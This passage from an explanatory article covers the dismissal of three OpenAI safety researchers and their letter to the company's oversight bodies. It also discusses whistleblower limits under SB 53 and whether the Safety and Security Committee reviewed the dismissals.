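- Wang said that the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had opened an executive's email. She had received access to the account for recruiting, and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.
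- Balesni said he believed that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the staff-run Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking information to the press and say they acted within the company's norms at the time. They argue that rules for working with outsiders were still being written during the Hugging Face investigation, and that colleagues can therefore no longer tell what might get them dismissed.

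In the letter, the three ask OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside assessors a place inside the company. They also ask it to preserve people's ability to monitor its models' reasoning, an ability they say is declining. Finally, they ask it to protect open discussion among its researchers and with outside safety groups, with clear rules about what the researchers may share.

According to the letter, directors also heard about at least one subject from someone close to the research. Balesni had been working on an agreement among AI companies to keep their models possible to monitor, and the three say he did this "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". They also mention rumors about the sharing of a "board-level memo". They say OpenAI never raised this with them, and the company has not publicly confirmed any connection to the dismissals.

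OpenAI may have good reasons for both the dismissals and its silence. A developer has to protect its secrets from thieves and rivals, and it cannot let each employee decide which rules to follow. Employers also rarely publish evidence against former staff, who might sue. But OpenAI would also benefit from silence if the dismissals were unjustified. Outsiders cannot judge who is right because neither OpenAI's investigation nor the messages to METR are available.

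SB 53 gives limited protection to employees in Korbak's position. It forbids retaliation against certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to people inside the company with the power to investigate, but it does not cover reports to an outside assessor such as METR. An employee could therefore lose their job for telling an assessor too much, without protection from the Act. If employees say too little, the assessor and the directors who read its findings may have incomplete information.

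The committee had a particular interest in these dismissals because two of the three people dismissed had worked on the investigation it was overseeing. It could ask to see the evidence against them and speak to them without any executive present. It does not appear to have replied publicly to the letter.

The committee may have acted without saying so publicly. *Who Is Zico Kolter* notes that Kolter has declined to say whether the committee ever blocked a release, citing confidentiality. The public learned of its requests for delays only through his testimony in Musk's lawsuit. The committee may have privately questioned OpenAI's executives about the dismissals, or it may have accepted their explanation without looking further.

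The three had worried in their letter that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but the company included METR among the four embedded assessors it announced in November. Nobody has said whether the committee insisted on including METR or OpenAI had always intended to. The committee could settle part of the matter without revealing secrets by saying whether it reviewed the evidence for the dismissals and whether employees may still bring concerns directly to its members.
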